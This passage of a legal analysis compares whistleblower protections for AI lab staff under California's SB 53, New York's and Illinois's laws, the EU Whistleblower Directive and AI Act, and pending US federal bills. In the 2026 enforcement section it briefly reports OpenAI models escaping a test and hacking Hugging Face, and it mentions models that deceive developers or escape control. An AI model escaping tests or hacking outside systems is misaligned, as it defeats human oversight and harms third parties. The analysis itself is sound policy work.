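Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the whistleblower section even after these amendments. They argued that California's general law was sufficient, that one industry shouldn't have special rules, and that researchers disagree about what is dangerous. The last point is fair, though the reasonable-cause test exists partly to handle such disagreement. In their letter, which the committee reproduces, they also cited Sarbanes-Oxley as protecting reports of substantial dangers to public health, but that law protects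 reports of fraud and securities violations.

AI companies also lobbied in private. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies had pressed Wiener's team over trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name who was involved. Anthropic gave what Wiener's spokesman called "technical assistance" and later endorsed the bill. These accounts are good evidence that companies wanted narrower protection, but they don't show who asked to remove contractors from the bill.

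The companies' reasons only weakly justify that change. The bill never protected disclosures to the press. To be protected, a contractor would have had to report to officials or to someone inside the company, as an employee must. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law.

### Is the protection an illusion?

Under the Act, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press misread the statute when it wrote that the Act creates a misleading impression of broad protection and that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, it covers only problems that have already led to injury or death. The Act's list of incidents, most of which require actual harm, determines which jobs make someone a covered employee, not what that employee may report.

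Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the test, which requires only reasonable cause to believe. But she is right that it is hard to form a belief about the amount of damage. An evaluator may know that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen and have no idea whether an attack would kill five people or five thousand. Some people will keep quiet rather than face that question from a company lawyer.

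LawAI views the Act more favourably, mainly because LawAI gives weight to reports of violations as well as reports of danger. It considers the protection for reporting violations a real advance for every employee. It agrees with much of the criticism of the protection for reporting dangers, and adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so a covered employee could make a protected report that the state has no obvious power to act on.

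Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, object that the Act relies on employees to report specific dangers from released models, when it could have required the companies to report them. They also cite a survey of staff at leading labs in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and people who respond to a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried. Still, the Attorney General's office evidently saw the problem, since it announced it was hiring an AI expert.

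### Enforcement in 2026

No official list of large frontier developers has become public. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI with confidence, and counted xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards xAI's total, so xAI almost certainly qualifies, and Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with the Act. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, so their status depends on how much computing power they used for training, which companies don't always disclose. *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies the rules should cover as one of the main choices still facing California (Ziosi, 2026).

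It isn't known how many whistleblowers have used the Act. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents.

The public accusations so far have come from outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer didn't intend) that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. An employee who read the framework as the Midas Project did would probably have had reasonable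 cause to report a violation, even if a court later preferred OpenAI's reading.

OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the Midas Project also said it had not done so for its Astra models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document but usually not whether the tests it describes took place, which is why the Act depends so heavily on employees.

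In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and Wiener called this omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, with a narrow exception for models that deceive their developers. But a covered employee could have warned the Attorney General about the escape if they reasonably believed it showed a danger of something much worse.

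OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in a formal investigation of the hack. His office says it is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

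On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses a California statute that lets plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of almost any other law. A broken safety framework could in principle support such a claim, even though only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, and none is a failure to follow a published framework. The practices are much more general, and include building superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape control. No ruling has become public. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5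 protects employees who volunteer information to a private group's lawyers, including the lawyers for these nonprofits.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed had its own whistleblower section, which covered contractors as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the final version relies instead on the state's existing whistleblower law.

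New York's workers probably lost little from this. The state's existing law already covers most contractors and protects reports of danger as well as violations. Because the RAISE Act makes safety frameworks binding, workers can now also report a breach as a violation of law. But New York doesn't require labs to run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, as California does.

Illinois's SB 315 is closer to California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that SB 315 has become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its whistleblower protections as similar to those in SB 53, including an anonymous internal channel and clear notice to covered employees of their rights. These protections add to the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which sets no minimum number of victims for reports of danger.

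SB 315 also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement that the September amendments removed from SB 53. An auditor may discover that a company has no testing team even if no employee reports it. California usually gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so employees there can report a cover-up sooner. Congress is considering bills that would override all three laws.

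### The evaluator under SB 53

If the lab in the test case is a large frontier developer in California, it has broken SB 53 twice, by failing to run the tests its framework promised and by claiming that it had. The evaluator can report either violation to the manager or the Attorney General. The complaint about the missing team was weak under most of the earlier laws, but here it is stronger than the complaint about the false claim, because the lab can't use good faith as a defense. The law applies whether or not the lab is publicly traded. Talking to the journalist is still unprotected.

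A lab with less revenue has no duty under SB 53 to follow its framework, so only the false report would be a violation. The Act does not cover a lab that has never trained a large enough model, so the evaluator would have to rely on the laws against deceptive advertising.

SB 53 also protects the evaluator for warning that a new model could help someone kill many people, even if the lab has said nothing false. Section 1102.5 alone did not protect that warning. As a covered employee, the evaluator can now give it to the manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority, but must have reasonable cause to believe that a single attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

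Suppose instead that the evaluator expects 49 deaths, the number LawAI uses to show how arbitrary the threshold is. On deaths alone, the report would fail. In practice the threshold is easier to meet, because serious injuries count too. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, according to the usual count, and severely injured about 50 more, which together would be just enough to meet it. An evaluator who fears a weapon that could kill 49 people can usually also say truthfully that it would badly injure several others. They should put that in the report, since the lab's lawyers will look for the number.

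The smaller number of people at risk matters much less if the lab has broken a promise. If the framework requires a test, the lab must run it even if the model turns out to threaten only 49 people, so the evaluator could report that nobody did.

If the evaluator is a contractor, the September amendments do not clearly protect them. They could argue that they are covered because California presumes workers are employees, and because two companies can sometimes be joint employers of one worker. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises AI developers to consider checking their contracts with outside suppliers for that reason. A tester who works full-time at the lab through a staffing agency might be protected. A consultant with several clients and their own business probably would not be, and in that case the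 lab could end the contract because of the warning without violating SB 53.

An evaluator employed by an outside testing organisation is in a similar position, because the Act bans retaliation by frontier developers, not by testing organisations. The evaluator could still rely on section 1102.5 if the lab broke its framework. But if the lab broke no law, the evaluator would have no protection for warning anyone about the model, and the lab could forbid such warnings through a non-disclosure agreement. Yet SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use outside testers.

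## The European Union's Whistleblower Directive and AI Act

The European Union has one broad whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), while the United States has dozens of narrow ones. The Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 those standards have also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. An evaluator in a lab's Dublin or Paris office can therefore have protection even for talking to a journalist, but the Directive may not protect a colleague in the same lab's San Francisco office.

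### Who and what the Directive covers

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants. The ban on retaliation also covers people who helped the whistleblower in confidence, colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and organisations that the whistleblower owns or works for.

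Protecting organisations makes a large difference to outside testers. The Directive counts cancelling a contract for goods or services as retaliation, along with industry-wide blacklisting, so a lab may not drop a testing organisation because one of its employees made a protected report. The American laws would usually allow this.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law only in certain areas, including product safety, consumer protection, public health, privacy and network security. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. People can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it.

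### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that, tell the whistleblower what they have done or plan to do. A worker may instead report directly to a public authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. New York, by contrast, normally expects workers to try their employer first.

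The Directive refers to reports made through the official channel, so an employee who only mentions a problem to a manager may have to argue that this counts as a report. Using the official channel as well is safer.

SB 53 protects no disclosures to the press or the public, but the Directive protects them in three situations:

- The whistleblower has already reported to an authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit.
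- The whistleblower reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The whistleblower reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little chance of working, for example because somebody may destroy the evidence.

An AI lab can release a model in much less than three months, so the second situation will often matter most. Koivula and Koch warn in their guide to the Directive for AI workers that member states have implemented the right to go public in different ways, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

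### Proof and contracts

Under the Directive, a whistleblower in court has to show only that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Unlike California's 90-day presumption, this has no time limit. However, the Directive does not require "clear and convincing" evidence from the employer, as the American contributing-factor test does, so a European employer may find the presumption easier to rebut.

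The Directive also overrides many of the contracts that American technology companies use. A whistleblower who meets its conditions does not break a non-disclosure agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Under the same condition, they are not liable for defamation or for disclosing trade secrets. Nor are they liable for how they obtained the information, unless they committed a separate crime to get it. No agreement can waive these rights, including an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute.

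These rules would have overridden OpenAI's old exit terms whenever the company used them against a protected report. Former employees would still not have been free to criticise the company on every subject, because the Directive protects only information about breaches.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

The single sentence of Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the AI Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable the same day.

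Those rules had bound companies since August 2025, so for a year an employee who reported a lab for breaking the AI Act had no clear protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a statement in which the Commission, the Union's executive, warned that people who broke non-disclosure agreements to report such breaches had no legal protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch pointed out that some reports might already be covered under another heading, such as consumer protection.

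The Union amended the AI Act just before Article 87 took effect. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Article 87, but it postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If a company skips the required checks on a high-risk system for screening job applicants, its employees may therefore have no breach of those duties to report until the end of 2027.

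The delay doesn't affect the rules on the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 55, a company whose model poses a "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. As in SB 53, missing safety systems can themselves be a violation, because a company can hardly evaluate its model if it has no one to test it. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

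### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Other members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that it isn't anonymous.

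According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office has given itself seven working days to confirm receipt of a report, fourteen to say whether it can handle the case, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases. The Commission is not known to have published figures on how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports.

Someone who reports anonymously keeps the Directive's protection if the employer later identifies them. But they would have to prove to a court that the report was theirs, so they should keep a copy and a record of when they sent it.

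The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities. But Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool existed, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. Their caution seems sensible while countries are still updating their laws to reflect Article 87, and a whistleblower may report to both.

### Voluntary promises and the Code of Practice

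The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code supplies the detail. The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to writing a safety framework, implementing it and reviewing it at least once a year. Each review must record any failure to follow the framework. Signatories also commit to providing suitable staff, money and computing power for managing risk, and a lab without a testing team would struggle to claim that it had done so. Most leading American labs signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

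The Code is much weaker on retaliation. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives seven examples of what would indicate one. Two concern whistleblowers: telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Because the items are examples joined by "and/or", a company could argue that it has a healthy culture without doing either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes them as examples.

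The Code's example on retaliation is broader than the Directive in one respect, since it covers information about a systemic risk even if nobody has broken a rule. But an employee would have trouble enforcing it because the Code creates no right to sue.

Breaking the Code is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is not legally binding, although it is the default way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance by other means. A lab that skipped a promised test could therefore argue that it had done something equally good.

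If the lab did nothing instead, it has probably broken Article 55 as well as the Code. An employee should name Article 55 in the report and cite the Code as evidence of what a careful company would have done. For example, it is safer to write "The lab has not done the model evaluation that Article 55 requires" than "The lab has broken its promise".

Consumer law may make some broken promises reportable too. Under the Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a business can mislead consumers by advertising that it follows a code of conduct and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in it. A false claim about safety tests can also be misleading, whether or not the company has signed a code. The Whistleblower Directive already covered breaches of the 2005 directive before the AI Act existed. But the practice must be likely to affect an average consumer's decisions, and a lab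 could argue, as it might to the FTC, that its practice was not.

### Where the protection runs out

Member states were slow to implement the Directive. The deadline was December 2021, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for missing it. All member states had passed a law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. However, a 2024 Commission report had found that several of these laws needed improvement in the breaches they covered and in their protections against retaliation.

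A directive binds governments, so a worker suing a private company normally has to rely on the national law that implements it. If that law lists the areas it covers and omits the AI Act, the company will argue that the report wasn't protected. The worker could answer that Article 87 of the AI Act is part of a regulation, a type of EU law that applies to companies directly. That is a good argument, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

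Koivula and Koch point out that it is also unclear whether the Directive covers risks from a model that a lab uses only internally. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so an employee who fears that an unreleased model will escape during testing may be reporting a risk the Act doesn't cover. The Directive also doesn't change the rules on classified information, which could matter to employees who work on defence contracts.

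### The evaluator in Dublin or Paris

Suppose the evaluator in the test case works in Dublin and the lab sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. The missing tests probably breach Article 55, and the false public report may break consumer law. The evaluator can report both problems to the AI Office, with or without reporting them to the company first. If the lab dismisses the evaluator, it has to prove that it had a good reason. If it can't, Irish courts and tribunals can award up to five years' pay, which is more than most American workers could expect in back pay.

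A contract that chooses California law would not remove this protection, because EU rules let employees keep the mandatory protections of the country where they normally work. Employees may have trouble finding the right national authority, however. When Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025, Ireland had not yet designated an official recipient for reports about AI, although its Protected Disclosures Commissioner could accept them.

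Whether the evaluator is protected for talking to the journalist depends on timing. If the evaluator speaks to the press a week after writing to the AI Office, the lab can argue that the authority hadn't had time to act and that the leak justified the dismissal. The evaluator would then need reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger, such as the release of an untested model within days. If the AI Office has not taken appropriate action by its deadline, the evaluator can go to the press without showing imminent danger.

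The result is much the same if the evaluator is a contractor, and it does not depend on whether the lab is publicly traded. If the evaluator works for an outside testing organisation, the Directive protects them against their employer and the organisation against the lab.

An evaluator who knows only that a new model could help someone kill many people still has a good case. Article 55 requires the lab to reduce systemic risks, so releasing the model without adequate safeguards could be a breach even if the lab has said nothing false. If the lab did everything the AI Act requires, or the model is too small for Article 55 to apply, national law may help. Irish law protects reports of a danger to someone's health or safety, and French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest. Neither country requires the report to involve a breach of the law or at least 50 victims. France also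 makes it a crime to obstruct a whistleblower's report.

### The evaluator in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore binds the lab in San Francisco, and an evaluator there can know about a breach of EU law. The AI Office's tool is open to people with a professional connection to the lab.

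The Directive protects a worker's job only if EU law governs the working relationship, as Koivula and Koch explain. It could therefore cover someone who lives abroad but has an EU employment contract, but it would not normally cover a Californian with a California contract. EU jurisdiction rules let employees sue a foreign employer where they normally work, but only if that place is in the Union, which doesn't help someone who works in San Francisco. A European court might hear the evaluator's case if a European subsidiary employed them, but most staff in California have an American employer.

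American law doesn't fill the gap. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover violations of foreign law, and SB 53 doesn't protect reports to the EU's AI Office. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets refers only to American officials and to attorneys, so sending the lab's confidential test plans there could expose the evaluator to a lawsuit in the United States.

Anonymity may therefore be the only protection the European system offers an evaluator in San Francisco. They would do better to report the breach first to California's Attorney General, as a failure to follow the lab's safety framework under SB 53. They could then report it to the AI Office, without disclosing trade secrets and preferably after consulting a lawyer. A colleague in Dublin who learned the same facts through their own work could report them to the AI Office with the Directive's full protection.

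## The federal bills of 2025 and 2026

An AI worker's protection depends heavily on where they work. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give workers throughout the United States the same minimum protection, including for reporting some dangers that break no law. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460.

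Neither version had become law by early December 2026. *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, from the bill tracker PolicySoup, showed the Senate version still in committee in July, and neither chamber is publicly known to have voted on it since. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What an AI worker could report

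The bill protects reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is either a breach of any federal law in connection with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker doesn't have to be right. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill's test is slightly stricter because the belief must also be reasonable.

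The bill has no separate category for false safety claims, so it protects a worker who reports one only if the claim seems to break federal law or hides a danger. Many would qualify, because a false claim to consumers may break the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act and a false claim to investors may break the securities laws. Shane Jones told the FTC that Microsoft was marketing an unsafe image generator as safe. If Microsoft had fired him for that, he would have had a federal legal claim under the bill. Microsoft might have replied that the bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, but the bill's example of such a product is a word processor, which is not much like an image generator.

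The bill also covers lies to regulators, because it is a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even in voluntary dealings. In June 2026 a Trump administration executive order called on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A lab could lawfully decline, but if it took part and invented its test results, an employee could report a violation.

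Missing safety systems are harder to report because no federal law requires an AI lab to have a testing team, so an employee who reports that the lab has none must connect its absence to a danger. California's SB 53 may require the team if the lab's safety framework promises one, but the only legal breaches the federal bill covers are breaches of federal law. An engineer in the lab's Texas office who reported only the broken promise would therefore have no protection under the bill, and Texas has no general whistleblower law for private employees.

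The requirement to show a broken law or a danger to the public has one important exception, for AI security vulnerabilities. These are any lapses in security that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An employee who finds that nobody is guarding a leading model's weights could report that alone, but could not do the same for a lack of testing.

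### How specific a danger must be

Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal civil servants, and a leading case on it concerned understaffing. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers. She said accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she later got her job back.

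Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened, but an evaluator at a lab that skips its tests usually can't, and would have to rely on other evidence, such as an earlier model's results or an outside researcher's findings. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

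Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of a test and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one did in 2026. To be protected under SB 53, that employee would have had to fear a catastrophe, whereas the federal bill would require only a serious threat to public safety or national security.

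### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The most disputed words in the bill concern the company's response to a danger. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, wants Congress to delete them. Its analysis of the bill, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), argues that the words have no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that courts would need years to settle their meaning. In the meantime, a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, to claim that the employee had nothing to report.

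Gitau and colleagues also say that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response. That overstates the burden, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief in each. But a company would find it easier to attack two beliefs than one, especially if the employee knew little about what managers were doing.

Timing may be a bigger problem. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model gives useful advice on spreading a pathogen, and tells a manager that afternoon. The lab has not yet failed to respond to the danger, because it has not had time to. If the manager dismisses the evaluator on Tuesday, the lab could argue that the report described a danger but no AI violation. The evaluator could answer that dismissing the person who found the danger is an inappropriate response, but that failure would have come after the report. A court might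 well be sympathetic, but the evaluator shouldn't have to depend on that.

The disputed words limit protection to people who think the company is neglecting a danger. Without them, every dangerous ability that evaluators report to managers as part of their job could count as a protected disclosure, and almost anyone on a testing team could challenge a dismissal as retaliation. The words may also help people who report missing safety systems, because a lab that knows about a danger and has nobody to deal with it would struggle to claim that it responded appropriately.

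Congress could keep that benefit and solve the timing problem by protecting anyone who reports a danger the company has not dealt with. The Initiative's simpler solution of deleting the words would also work. A danger the company has fully controlled is probably no longer "substantial", so the older standard already excludes some routine findings.

### Where to report, and how soon to sue

A worker may report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill doesn't require the agency to be federal. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators to the list, but a state attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency and may already qualify. The list doesn't include journalists.

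A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker can take the case to a jury in federal court, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith.

The bill bars a lawsuit six years after the retaliation or three years after the worker learned the relevant facts, whichever comes first. Gitau and colleagues instead describe the limit as "whichever is later". These limits apply only to lawsuits. Workers must first file a complaint, for which the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives them 90 days. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration already applies that deadline to an anti-money-laundering law with a similar structure. A worker who relied on the six-year limit could therefore lose the claim after 90 days.

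The contributing-factor test also comes from the aviation law. A worker who wins receives reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who was out of work for six months would get about $280,000 in double back pay if a court counted only salary, and about $557,000 if it also counted equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, so the Initiative wants the bill to mention it explicitly.

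### What the bill would do about contracts

No contract or company policy can waive the rights in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and an employer can't force a worker into arbitration before they seek relief. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, presents the bill as an answer to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, which discourage staff from going to the government.

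The bill would have done less for Daniel Kokotajlo. It protects former employees from losing benefits because they made a protected report, but Kokotajlo's equity was at risk because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have required him to stop criticising the company. The bill doesn't give anyone a right to criticise a company in public.

It also doesn't penalise a company for giving employees an unlawful contract. An employee who reads a broad confidentiality clause may keep quiet without learning that it is unenforceable. The Initiative therefore proposes a ban modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which allows the agency to punish a company for a contract's wording alone.

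### Other changes the Initiative wants

Several of the Initiative's other proposals would increase the penalties for retaliation or make it easier to prove. A company could owe a civil penalty of up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a lab with $5 billion in revenue. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison. Workers everywhere would also gain California's 90-day presumption of retaliation.

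The visa proposal addresses a threat that most whistleblower laws do not. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. A worker on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, and few retaliation cases end that quickly. The Initiative would let such workers stay and work for up to two years once they had made a credible showing of retaliation, with renewals while the case continued.

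Gitau and colleagues also want judges to be able to protect a worker's job while the case is pending. The bill may already provide some of this protection. Under the aviation law's procedures, the Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate a worker before the case is over, although federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The most ambitious proposal would protect some disclosures to the public. A worker could go to the press if earlier reports had not led to adequate action, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels seemed futile or likely to lead to retaliation. These conditions resemble those in the European Union's Whistleblower Directive. Federal civil servants already have a version of this right, although Gitau and colleagues call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law. Chambers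 spoke to a newspaper, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. Congress would be extending the right to private workers, though AI workers may know secrets more dangerous to publish than police staffing levels.

### The amendment to the defence bill

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also tried to attach the protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal as amendment 6115, one of more than 500 that senators submitted on 24 June 2026. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for a later vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and the amendment is not publicly known to have been adopted.

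The amendment's advantage over S. 1792 is that Congress is much more likely to pass a defence bill than a separate bill on AI whistleblowers. Commentators disagree about what the amendment would change. Sayidali and colleagues call it nearly identical to S. 1792 but say it strengthens the bill by covering contractors as well as employees. But S. 1792 already covers current and former independent contractors, as the same three writers noted in the Initiative's analysis a month earlier.

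### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would regulate AI labs as well as protect their staff. The text, dated 2 June 2026, is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Violators could be fined up to $1 million a day.

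Section 113 would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law. It would provide double back pay and the other main remedies in Grassley's bill. According to the summary, it covers only violations, so a worker who reported a danger that broke no law would apparently have no protection.

The draft would still help with missing systems. If a large lab promised tests in its framework and had nobody to run them, it would be breaking federal law, and an employee anywhere in the country could report it without proving a danger. Grassley's bill would do this only if Congress also made the frameworks binding. But Grassley's bill covers breaches of any federal law connected with AI, while section 113 may not cover a false claim that breaks only the FTC Act, because that Act isn't specifically about AI.

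For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development, probably including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would not override laws of general applicability, which should include the three states' general whistleblower laws.

Workers in California would lose the most. They could still report a lab that broke its framework, because the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects reports of federal violations. But they would lose SB 53's anonymous channel and its protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. In New York and Illinois, general laws protect workers who report dangers, and that protection would probably survive.

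### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte followed the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would require a developer to publish and follow a safety framework if, over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The low revenue threshold would cover a well-funded lab with relatively little revenue. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework.

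The bill's definitions and framework rules do not mention whistleblowers. The bill as a whole reportedly gives them no protection and overrides state laws on the same subject. If both reports are correct, its effect on employees would depend on how much state law it left in force. Californians could still use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the new federal duties if the bill does not override general employment laws. The engineer in Texas would have no protection for reporting a clear violation.

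Passing Grassley's bill as well would solve this problem, because breaking a framework would then be a violation of federal law that any AI worker could report. Obernolte has sponsored both bills, so the omission need not mean he opposes protecting whistleblowers. But Congress could easily pass one without the other.

### Protection that federal contractors already have

Some AI lab employees may already have federal protection for reporting a danger, because their employers sell to the government. 41 U.S.C. 4712 protects employees of contractors and grantees of most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 protects employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

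Both laws protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and reports of violations of law related to a federal contract. If a lab used a false safety report to win government work, an employee could report that. Permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general, officials who oversee the contract, and anyone at the company responsible for investigating misconduct. The contributing-factor test applies, and employees have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general.

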